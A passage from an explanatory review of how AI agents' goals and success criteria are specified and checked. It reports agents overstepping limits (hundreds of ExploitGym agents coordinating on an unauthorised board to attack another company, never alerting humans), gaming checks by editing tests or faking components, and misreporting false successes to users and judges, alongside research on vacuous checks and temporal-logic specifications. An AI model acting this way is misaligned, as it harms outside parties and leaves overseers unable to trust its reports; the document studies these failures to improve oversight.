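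The unsolved tasks were nevertheless closely connected with what happened. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Part of this gap may arise because an agent that solves its task has no reason to keep looking around.

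Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task and others that they saw no way to do it, but none looked for one. Matter's reporting tool might have helped here. But that tool also failed when agents had no explicit ban, and the ExploitGym agents did have a clear limit on which weakness they could use, so the incident doesn't show that a reporting tool would have been enough.

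### What persistence and training contributed

OpenAI values persistence because long, complex tasks require it, but thinks it amplified the problem here. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to methods outside the rules. Agents allowed more reasoning tokens were also more likely to join the message board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

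The link with reasoning tokens has two possible explanations. A persistent agent may become more willing to break rules as its legitimate options run out. Or any agent that runs longer has more chances to come across the board. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare agents of different persistence after the same amount of work.

OpenAI has more direct evidence from training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent went outside its permitted tools to set the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from past training and found that such behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the internal model. The model had therefore been learning from accidentally impossible tasks to look for a way around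 the rules before anyone gave it ExploitGym.

This is plausible, but it describes a single model's history. The model presumably also became more capable during that training, and OpenAI had no otherwise identical model trained without those rewards for comparison.

### Two accounts of the motive

The two reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI's explanation is that they tried to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

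| Apparent motive | Agents that expressed it | Share for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | about 60% |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 | about 30% |

Most of the agents expressed both motives. Wijk and colleagues say that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully. The figures do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, which would still fit a substantial minority of the agents.

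However, other evidence supports their reading. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the test's answers, but they didn't rely on those answers because they expected the scorer to reject any not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers alone would have earned full marks. An agent that believes it has the answer but will still fail has more to gain from studying the scorer than from finding another solution.

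Keeping solutions out of reach should remove most of the temptation if agents mainly want solutions, but if they mainly want to satisfy the scorer, they will keep looking for information about it as long as the task is impossible and a pass is the only good outcome. An agent's concern for its own score doesn't explain all of this behavior. In 21 of the 100 cases, the classifier also found a wish to help other agents, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

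### Demand, reward, training or containment

An impossible demand makes cheating more likely, but it isn't the only cause, since agents also cheat on solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues examined some runs that an automatic monitor had flagged on the original programming tasks, and most of them did contain cheating. How often an agent cheats on impossible tasks can also depend on its instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of a set of impossible tasks under one set of instructions and on 1% of the same tasks under another.

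Another possible cause of the cheating is the reward, meaning what the agent expects to count as success. The interest in the scorer and the small effect of repeated feedback both support this. But Matter's agents cheated just as often when they only had to report whether the tests passed. They may still have treated a pass as the real goal because earlier training had rewarded passes, in which case the effects of reward and training are hard to separate.

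Training also helps explain why models behave so differently under identical conditions. With the general policy and the reporting tool, Qwen cheated in 16 of 16 runs and Luna in 5. But a model's behaviour can still change after training. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, but the result agrees with what Zhong and colleagues and Matter found.

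Containment explains how much damage agents do better than it explains whether they try to break rules. An agent that fakes a component in a closed test harms nobody outside it, but the same readiness to break rules in a poorly contained environment led to an attack on another company. Barriers can also block particular shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but other kinds of cheating remained.

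The most convincing explanation is that impossible tasks give agents an opportunity to cheat, and training makes some of them quick to take it. Clear rules and an easy way to report the problem can prevent much of the cheating, and containment limits who is harmed when they don't. In these experiments, agents reliably failed without cheating only when they had both a specific prohibition and a usable way to report. The evidence on training is the weakest part of this explanation, because none of these studies trained otherwise identical models in different ways.

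An experiment that separates the four causes would have to vary each of them independently, in a simulation with no connection to real systems:

- **Demand:** each task has a solvable and an impossible version that look the same at the start.
- **Reward:** the agent learns either that only a pass counts, or that a correct report of impossibility counts as much as a pass.
- **Training:** two copies of one model receive the same further training, except that one copy gets rewards for shortcuts on broken tasks and the other for reporting that the tasks are broken.
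- **Containment:** the simulated barriers around forbidden systems are either weak or strong.

This gives 16 combinations. With 25 runs of each, each of the four comparisons has 200 runs per side, enough to detect a difference between 10% and 20% cheating about four times in five. Researchers would need more runs to see how the causes interact. These interactions seem important because, in Matter's results, the reporting tool helped only when combined with a rule. They should also train several copies each way, because two copies can differ by chance.

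The researchers should count attempts to cheat as well as successes, and record how often agents wrongly report that a solvable task is impossible. If the demand is the main cause of cheating, both copies of the model will cheat far more on the impossible versions. If training is the main cause, the copy rewarded for shortcuts will cheat more than the other copy on the solvable versions too. If the agents are responding to the score, giving credit for honest reports will reduce cheating in both copies. Stronger barriers should reduce the simulated damage whatever the cause, but if they also reduce the number of attempts, containment affects what the agents choose to do as well as what they are able to do.

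## What agents do when the success criterion is too weak

When an agent passes a test for an impossible task, something must be wrong. A pass on a feasible task is much less informative if the success criterion is weak, because the agent could have passed without doing the work. It may not have broken any rule, and it may even believe it succeeded.

### Passing because nothing happened

The hospital manager's standing order, □(ordered → ◇delivered), is satisfied if nobody ever places an order, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, if somebody has unplugged the order terminal so that no orders can be placed, a robot with a flat battery satisfies it.

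Vacuous passes are easy to miss in model checking, because the tool produces a counterexample when a formula fails but no explanation when it holds. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. They call a pass vacuous if some part of the formula makes no difference, so that the formula stays true whatever one puts in its place. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, who later worked on Prompt-LTL, showed that nobody has to try every replacement. For a part that occurs once, it is enough to try "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. The standing order needs two tests:

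- Replace "delivered" with "false". The formula becomes □¬ordered, so if it still holds, nobody ever orders anything.
- Replace "ordered" with "true". The formula becomes □◇delivered. This holds if, for example, an old parcel has been on the ward's shelf since before the robot arrived and "delivered" only means that a parcel is there.

If the first replacement makes the formula false, the model checker can show the engineer a run in which somebody orders a parcel and the robot delivers it.

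Some vacuous passes are harmless. A rule about fire alarms passes vacuously in a model without fires, and the engineer may be happy with that. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers dismiss some of the vacuous passes that tools find, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. An engineer may therefore wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter.

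Checks on an agent's finished work can be vacuous too. "No undelivered parcels are left in the pharmacy" is true if the robot throws them all into the incinerator. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 checks of this kind in a catalogue of agent workflows that they had already reviewed and released. An agent could pass such a check at the first attempt by deleting the file it was supposed to correct. Another check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it only recognised citations that resembled those in its reference list, so an invented case from an unknown series of law reports passed unexamined.

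Requiring that the thing being checked exists fixes a vacuous check, but it doesn't fix what Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, where the check is demanding but the agent supplies the value being checked. For example, a ward might require delivery within ten minutes but take the delivery time from the robot's own log. To avoid this, the ward needs to time deliveries with a clock that the robot can't set.

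### Making the assumptions fail

An agent can satisfy a conditional goal vacuously by making its condition false. Suppose the manager writes, "If the pharmacist keeps handing out parcels, both wards keep getting deliveries." A robot that stops the pharmacist from handing out parcels satisfies this goal.

D’Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, study the problem for controllers that a computer designs from a specification. In a hospital version of their example, the robot can start its shift by waiting at the pharmacy's hatch, from which it can reach both wards. Or it can enter the stockroom, whose door then locks for good. It can't deliver anything from there, but it can block the shelves so that the pharmacist has nothing to hand out. Three controllers satisfy the manager's goal:

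| Controller | What it does | Best-effort | Assumption-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always enters the stockroom and blocks the shelves | no | no |
| 2 | Always waits at the hatch and serves the wards in turn | yes | yes |
| 3 | Sometimes behaves like controller 1 and sometimes like controller 2 | yes | no |

The last two columns are conditions that D’Ippolito and colleagues define to exclude bad solutions. "Best-effort" has a different meaning here from the one in Aminof and colleagues' work:

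- A controller is *best-effort* if, whenever it has made the assumption impossible, no other controller that satisfies the specification could have kept it possible from that point.
- A controller is *assumption-preserving* if it never makes the assumption impossible while the environment could still have fulfilled it.

Controller 1 fails the best-effort test at the start of the shift, because controller 2 satisfies the same specification and lets the pharmacist work. Controller 3 passes because, once the robot is in the stockroom, it can't deliver any parcels the pharmacist would produce, so blocking the shelves is the only way left to satisfy the specification. The stricter condition excludes controller 3, since the pharmacist could have kept working if the robot had stayed out of the way.

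The designer can avoid comparing controllers by choosing an assumption that no controller can make false from any state. Every controller that satisfies the specification then meets both conditions. In the hospital, for example, the manager could keep the robot out of the stockroom.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In D'Ippolito and colleagues' main example, a robot arm in a factory moves products between tools, and the specification assumes that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let each finished product return as a raw one. New products then arrive only if the arm finishes the old ones, so an arm that does nothing makes the assumption false and satisfies the specification. They fix this by assuming only that the environment eventually returns each product the arm finishes. An idle arm can't make this assumption false, because it finishes no products for the environment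 to return.

### Agents that say they have finished

Language model agents often face an even weaker criterion. As Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the most widely used agent frameworks treat a step as finished when the agent itself reports that it is.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents' reports of success are wrong. A run counts as a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In one case, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed the booking and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. The study uses two existing sets of tasks. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In AppWorld, they write code to operate personal apps such as email and music players, then record "success" or "fail" in a database.

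| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| False successes | 616 (36%) | 1,425 (76%) |
| Lowest rate for a model | 13% (GPT-5.2) | 67% (LLaMA-3) |
| Highest rate for a model | 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) | 89% (DeepSeekCoder) |

All these percentages are shares of failed runs. On tau2-bench, where agents completed most tasks, only about 6% of all 9,876 runs were false successes. The range from 13% to 89% also combines different tasks, model generations and ways of counting. The AppWorld models are older, and Advani left out agents that stopped without recording a result and two agent designs that recorded "success" whatever happened. On tau2-bench, a program classified failures by phrases in the agent's last message, and about a fifth fitted neither category clearly. People who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with the program on 91.5%.

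Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned for longer, but it tended to use that written reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports a related problem, in which agents that couldn't resolve a request sometimes changed what the user had asked for and then claimed success.

On AppWorld, false successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks, 76% at the middle level of difficulty and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. The agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped looking too soon. A selection effect may also explain part of the pattern. Agents can usually correct the mistakes they notice in an easy task, so the failures that remain are mostly ones they didn't notice.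 Easy tasks don't necessarily produce more false successes in total, because agents may fail them less often.

False successes made up 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, compared with 45% for the airline and about 47% for the shop. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the repair worked, so an agent that wrongly says "your connection is working again" may be corrected at once. This is a promising explanation for the lower rate, but it relies on one set of tasks with 15 false successes, and those tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

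### Why automated judges missed it

Companies often use a second language model to judge from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several sets of instructions. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

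Among failed runs, the judges rated those that ended in confident language as considerably more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when it judged runs without seeing the agent's last message. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better, but any judge that only reads the transcript has to infer what is in the database.

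Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, where they seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. This score is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the AppWorld comparison was between false successes and admitted failures, with no real successes. A perfect judge would mark all of these tasks as failed and would also score about 0.5.

A simple statistical classifier that used word patterns in the transcripts did better on tau2-bench, scoring 0.83 to the best judge's 0.64. Advani says that when each method flags a tenth of the runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The scores give a fairer comparison than these percentages, because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. With that many false successes, the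 judge could have found at most about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of its runs.

Half of the classifier's flags at that rate were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person then checks the database. But the classifier would be a poor success criterion. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges changed in about 20% to 25% of cases. An agent rewarded for passing could learn to write that way.

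### Agents that test the wrong thing

An agent asked to test its own work before it stops has to choose the test. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a fresh computer, and asked them to install everything the code needed. A hidden check then ran a shortened version of an experiment from the paper. The five models passed between 7.8% (GPT-5.4-Mini) and 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) of the 51 tasks.

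In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped by itself instead of running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of these runs and partial success in 32. In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent had run a program from the paper's code or a similar test, but not one that covered what the experiment needed. In the other 16, it had only imported a library, run a toy example or written the report.

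In a task involving AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tried it on a tiny artificial model and reported success. The hidden check was meant to train a real language model for three steps, but it failed immediately because a package was missing.

Wang and colleagues see this as a problem of judgement, and the agents could have worked out a better test from the paper. But the criterion they were given was also weak, because their instructions were only to set up the software and "run a simple test", and the toy model met that requirement. Not all 102 runs would have succeeded if the agents had continued. In one, GPT-5.4-Mini couldn't adapt a program from 2011 to modern libraries, and it reported this.

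Tools built for this kind of work have a similar problem. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools' own signs of success, such as an installation command that ends without an error, with a separate inspection of the result. On 100 Python projects, success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher by the tools' own signs than by the inspection. The largest gap was for the measure in *EnvBench* (2025), a benchmark that analyses a project's code for missing components without running the code. By that measure 90% of the projects passed, but only 38% did when the inspector tried to load the components.

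*EnvBench* acknowledges that its measure misses problems that appear only when the program runs. But the measure requires fewer resources than running each project's tests, so the benchmark can include many more projects.

The inspection in *SetupX* can also be wrong. One language model, the "Prosecutor", looks for faults, and another, the "Judge", decides whether they are real. Matter found that the SetupX tool itself usually accepted faked components. Unlike Advani's judges, however, these models can run commands on the finished system, so they don't have to rely on what the agent reports.

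### What a stricter criterion costs

Making a weak criterion stricter catches many failures. In *DeployBench*, a general search for error messages caught 82 of the 181 failures, and only the checks specific to each task caught the other 99.

For every task, Wang and colleagues manually set up the software, chose a suitable experiment and wrote the check. This took so much work that the benchmark has only 51 tasks. They also had to shorten the experiments to fit the time available, for instance by training a model for one round. Running each experiment in full would catch more faults but could take days.

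A stricter criterion may also reject good work. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of correct work, independently of the others, then ten checks together reject 18% of it, and 20 checks reject 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass a new check as well as an existing one can't let more bad work through, but it can cause good work to fail. They recommend adding language model judges only in this way, so that an agent that fools the judge still has to pass the original check.

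A success criterion that is strict enough for one attempt may be too weak for an agent that can keep trying. If a check accepts 1.8% of bad attempts and an agent makes ten independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 17%.

A strict criterion makes a feasible task impossible when it requires something outside the agent's control. For example, if one of a project's tests fails because of an old bug in the project, no legitimate installation can satisfy the criterion "all the project's tests pass." Agents with impossible tasks often fake components or edit the tests. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by counting only failures that the installation caused. The Judge dismisses charges about optional components or outside causes. But somebody then has to decide what caused each failure, and an agent has a reason to blame the project.

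The hospital manager might require a nurse's signature for every parcel. This would catch the robot that leaves parcels in the corridor. But if one ward has no nurse at the desk at night, night deliveries there become impossible. If the manager then accepts anybody's signature, a visitor can sign for a parcel meant for another ward. A scanner on the ward's shelf that reads the parcel's label would work at any hour and wouldn't depend on the robot's own report. Requiring a scan would be a better criterion than requiring a signature, without being stricter in every respect.

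### Testing the criterion itself

One legitimate success under the agent's own conditions, with the same tools, permissions and time, is enough to show that a criterion isn't too strong. Wang and colleagues wrote an installation script for each task and confirmed that all 51 passed. A single success doesn't show that the check accepts other correct solutions, so trying several different ones is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues' checks also look for results in more than one place, so that an agent doesn't fail for using a different folder.

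Showing that a criterion isn't too weak is harder, because there is no complete list of the ways to do a job badly. The manager can at least check that the criterion rejects a robot that does nothing and one that destroys the parcels. The manager can also check that the robot can't make any of the goal's assumptions false. An engineer can then deliberately damage correct work and count how often the criterion still accepts it.

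Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their repaired checks. None of 209 damaged pieces of work passed, which suggests a false-acceptance rate of at most 1.8%. But they had used the same kinds of damage to find and repair faults in the checks. When they tried new kinds of damage on the unchanged checks, 23.3% of the damaged work passed. The low rate therefore applied only to the kinds of damage the team had already thought of.

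The method includes two useful precautions. The programs and AI models that damage the work have no access to the check, so they can't steer the damage toward or away from its weak points. Each piece of work also counts as damaged because of what was done to it, regardless of the check's result. Otherwise an engineer might dismiss every change the check missed as harmless, and the measured rate of false acceptance would fall to zero however bad the check was.

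The manager can test the shelf scanner in the same way before relying on it. A porter makes correct deliveries by different routes, by day and night, and the scanner should accept them all. Colleagues who don't know how the scanner works then stage failures, such as an empty box with the right label, a parcel on the wrong ward's shelf or a label without a box. Once the robot is in service, a nurse opens a random sample of the accepted parcels each week and compares the contents with the orders. This can reveal empty boxes that passed the scanner, as well as failures that nobody thought to stage.

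## Whether people can write and read the specifications they intend

The manager can't check the robot's specification the way a nurse checks a parcel's contents against the order, because the intention behind the specification exists only in the manager's head. All five options for the goal depend on the manager being able to express this intention precisely and notice if the text means something else. Experiments suggest that people often fail at both, even when the specification is one line long.

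### Why specification is the bottleneck

Preparing a specification often takes longer than checking it. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) describes a project that used a model checker on the design of an automated air traffic control system. People spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the checks ran for less than 10. In a follow-up study of many alternative designs, preparing the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each, or about 135 hours in total. The inputs included models of the system as well as specifications, so only part of the preparation time was spent on goals. Rozier expects synthesis to eventually take over much of the modelling, but somebody will still have to supply the formula.

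The people who know what a system is for often haven't written it down in a usable form. According to Rozier, some of NASA's critical systems never get formal requirements, and others get them only when testing starts. One sentence in a requirements document may mix how the system is built, how it should behave and why it complies with a rule. Such problems are expensive to fix late. Rozier cites estimates that about 70% of faults arise in the early design phases, where engineers find only 3.5% of them, and that removing a fault at the end costs 300 to 1,000 times as much.

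Tools can find some bad formulas without knowing what the author meant. Besides the vacuity checks that hardware engineers use, Rozier's examples include:

- A *satisfiability* check asks whether any run at all satisfies the formula. Rozier recommends checking the formula's negation too, because if no run satisfies the negation, the formula excludes nothing.
- A *realizability* check asks whether any system could satisfy the formula whatever the environment does, so it finds specifications that are too strong.

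### How often people misread and miswrite formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, explain that their study began with a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. They decided to test how well people understand linear temporal logic, which has two operators besides □ and ◇:

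- ○P ("next P") is true if P holds in the next state.
- P U Q ("P until Q") is true if Q holds in some state, now or later, and P holds in every state before that one.

Participants put formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most of the questions were about a panel with three coloured lights. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later tested five more groups, three of them on a version of the logic for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the first three rows:

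| Group | People | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in an applied logic course | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who already knew some temporal logic | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students in a later year of the logic course, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students in a course on self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
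| Attenders of a research symposium on temporal logic | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students who had only read the textbook | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and some of the symposium's experts had only 15 minutes, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Judging a given run was easier than writing or reading a formula. In the later study, the share of wrong judgements ranged from 2% to 27%.

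Good teaching seems to help. Students in a 2023 course on self-programming agents got 92% of the answers right when they took the earlier test after a lecture. But the course is about building agents from temporal logic, and a hospital manager is unlikely to take it.

### Two mistakes in the robot's instructions

The commonest mistake in writing formulas in the 2022 study was to leave out "always". Suppose the manager wants every order to lead to a delivery and writes

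ordered → ◇delivered

without the □ in front. The formula now concerns only the first state. If nobody has ordered anything when the robot starts up, the formula is already true, and the robot can ignore every order that comes later.

The second mistake concerns "eventually". Suppose the robot must hand over exactly one dose of a medicine, and the manager writes

◇(dose ∧ ○□¬dose).

This means that at some point the robot hands over a dose and never does so again. It looks right, but a robot that hands over doses at nine, ten and eleven o'clock and then stops also satisfies it, because the formula is true of the last dose. The manager was assuming that "eventually" picks out the *first* dose. A correct version has to exclude earlier doses:

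¬dose U (dose ∧ ○□¬dose).

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with the same pair of formulas, about a blue light. In the 2024 study, 14 people, including some at the research symposium, wrote the wrong version for a similar question. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper.

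"Until" causes trouble mainly for readers. About half of the 57 logic students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud took "P until Q" to be true even if Q never happens, provided P continues. Many people would understand "the medicine drawer stays locked until a nurse signs" in the same way. But the formula locked U signed is false if no nurse ever signs, even if the drawer stays locked. The robot can't make a nurse sign, so the formula demands too much. Other participants thought P has to stop when Q starts. They would expect the drawer to unlock when a nurse signs, which the formula doesn't require.

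Rozier's checks would catch some of these errors. A vacuity check would flag the missing "always" in a model where the robot starts with no orders, and a realizability check would reject the clause about the drawer. But the formula that allows three doses passes all three checks, because it is a sensible requirement, though not the intended one.

Participants took these tests without the tools that engineers usually have in practice, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues argue that a tool will not necessarily expose a mistake, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way. For example, an engineer who believes that "eventually" means the first occasion may program the robot accordingly, and the model checker will then report no error.

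### Judging whether a specification is safe

The hospital could hire an expert to write the formula, but the manager would still have to judge whether a robot that obeys it will do what the hospital needs. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this skill with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved.

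Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. The two kinds of invalid specification demand too much and too little, respectively.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. This is the dangerous kind of error for the hospital, because the manager would approve specifications that are too weak.

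Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore don't fully explain the difficulty. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), and people who had it were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues had also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable for people, and found that none had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

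A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether better training would help. It compared three groups: one without active learning, one with it, and one with both active learning and feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly, so the improvement on the earlier 45% can't be credited to active learning. Participants in both studies worked with a game they had just learned, and a manager who knows the hospital well may judge better than they did.

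### Patterns and translation

One remedy is to spare the author from writing formulas. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected specifications from industry and research and sorted them into patterns with blanks to fill in. The standing order fits the "response" pattern, in which one event must always lead to another. A manager who picks this pattern can't forget the □, because the template already contains it. Claudio Menghi and colleagues later built a similar catalogue for robots from hundreds of missions described in ordinary language.

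In two controlled experiments published in 2020, Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun found that people understood properties written as patterns better than properties written in linear temporal logic. This is good evidence that patterns are easier to read, but the manager also has to pick the right one. For example, the robotics catalogue distinguishes visiting places in order from visiting them in *strict* order, and someone who overlooks the difference can choose the wrong template and still fill it in without error.

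Language models can translate whole sentences into formulas, so the manager need not know the patterns. In 2016, Rozier wrote that the translators then available saved work and were easy to learn, but that it was hard to measure how closely their results matched what the designer intended. Part of the problem is that English is ambiguous. When Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students for a formula stating that a light "will turn on", some wrote formulas that required the light to be off first. That reading was reasonable but not the intended one. A translator must also choose between these readings, and if it doesn't report its choice, the manager may never learn that the sentence was ambiguous.

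nl2spec, a tool that Matthias Cosler and colleagues presented in 2023, makes some of these choices visible. It shows which piece of the sentence became which piece of the formula and lets the user correct each pair. The user still has to read logic, however, and people tend to approve what they read. Suppose a translator gets 90 sentences out of 100 right. If the manager catches fewer than half of the other ten, as Siu and colleagues' participants did with specifications that allowed a losing plan, more than five wrong formulas go into use with the manager's approval.

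### Showing runs instead of formulas

Judging a run is easier than reading a formula, so several tools show the author what a formula allows. *STL Debugger* takes a formula in signal temporal logic and produces an example of behaviour that satisfies it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that, for a set of driving scenarios, such examples exposed differences between what the formulas meant and what their writers intended, even when the writers had a background in logic. This evidence comes from one team's experience with its own formulas.

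*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a guided interface that people with no training in logic used to build temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour. Most reported understanding the interface after some exploration, though some had trouble with constraints and with relations between agents. This is encouraging, but mistakes are easier to correct in a query than in a specification, because a user who gets an odd answer can ask again, while a robot given the wrong specification will act on it.

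A single example can also mislead. The first run that satisfies the faulty dose formula may well contain exactly one dose. It is more useful to show a run on which two candidate formulas *disagree*, and Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a method on this idea:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or not.
2. The computer lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels, and takes a short one as its hypothesis.
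3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a run that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other.
4. The user labels that run. The label eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, together with every other formula that disagrees with it.
5. When no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis on any run, the computer returns the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. At one point the hypothesis requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while a rival hypothesis also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The computer shows the user a run with two pickups and then a delivery. The user rejects it, which rules out the first hypothesis without anyone reading a formula. The whole specification takes 16 labels if the user gives a hint in ordinary language along the way, and 20 otherwise.

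On 36 test specifications, the method found every target when it compared all the rival formulas, using an average of about six labels beyond the initial ten. There were up to 5.1 million candidates. But the user in these experiments was a program that never mislabelled a run. The basic method permanently deletes every formula that conflicts with a label, so one wrong label can delete the correct formula. If a person had an independent 3% chance of mislabelling each run, the chance of getting 16 labels right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The method needs a trial with real users, and probably a way for them to retract a label.

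Even so, this method is the most promising of these remedies for choosing a deadline. If two candidate specifications differ only in whether they allow ten minutes or twelve, any nurse can choose between them by saying whether a delivery after eleven minutes is acceptable. Roy and Huang tested a version without timed operators, so a ten-step deadline would need a very long formula, but they designed the method so that others can replace its parts.

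Labels on single runs cannot show how likely success must be or whether the agent must make the best attempt, because neither requirement is a property of a single run. The nurse can call one late parcel unacceptable without having a view on how many late parcels a year would be too many.

### Refining goals that are too coarse to learn from

A specification can match its author's intent exactly and still give a learning agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program for such cases. It works on goals made of stages, each requiring the agent to get from one region to another while avoiding certain places.

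Suppose the robot's instruction is to go to the main lobby and then to the ward, and one corner of the lobby slopes down into the cellar. Some routes to the lobby end in that corner, and the robot keeps failing the second stage. When the success rate for a stage stays below a threshold that the user has set, AutoSpec looks at sample runs and tries four repairs in turn:

1. Shrink the target region to the part the agent has managed to reach, and add places where it got into trouble to the ones it must avoid.
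2. Add a waypoint between the two regions.
3. Remove starting points from which the agent failed, such as the corner of the lobby.
4. Look for another route to the target through regions that the specification already mentions.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined goal also satisfies the original. They report that agents trained this way learned tasks that existing methods couldn't handle.

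The guarantee is only that any run satisfying the refined goal also satisfies the original. If the original goal wrongly allows three doses, the refined goal may allow them too, because AutoSpec knows only the original text and not what else the manager wanted. The refinement can also exclude runs that the manager would have liked. If the robot has so far reached only the near end of a ward, the first repair may drop the far end from the target, and patients there would get their parcels later or not at all. Somebody should therefore read the refined goal before the robot uses it, which again depends on people being able to read specifications.

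### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Given these results, one can argue that people shouldn't write goals down at all. Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for this in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks giving a powerful machine a fixed objective is a mistake, because people will leave out things they care about. Instead, he thinks the machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. If a nurse pulls the robot back from a doorway, it should conclude that it has misunderstood what people want, even if no rule mentions the doorway.

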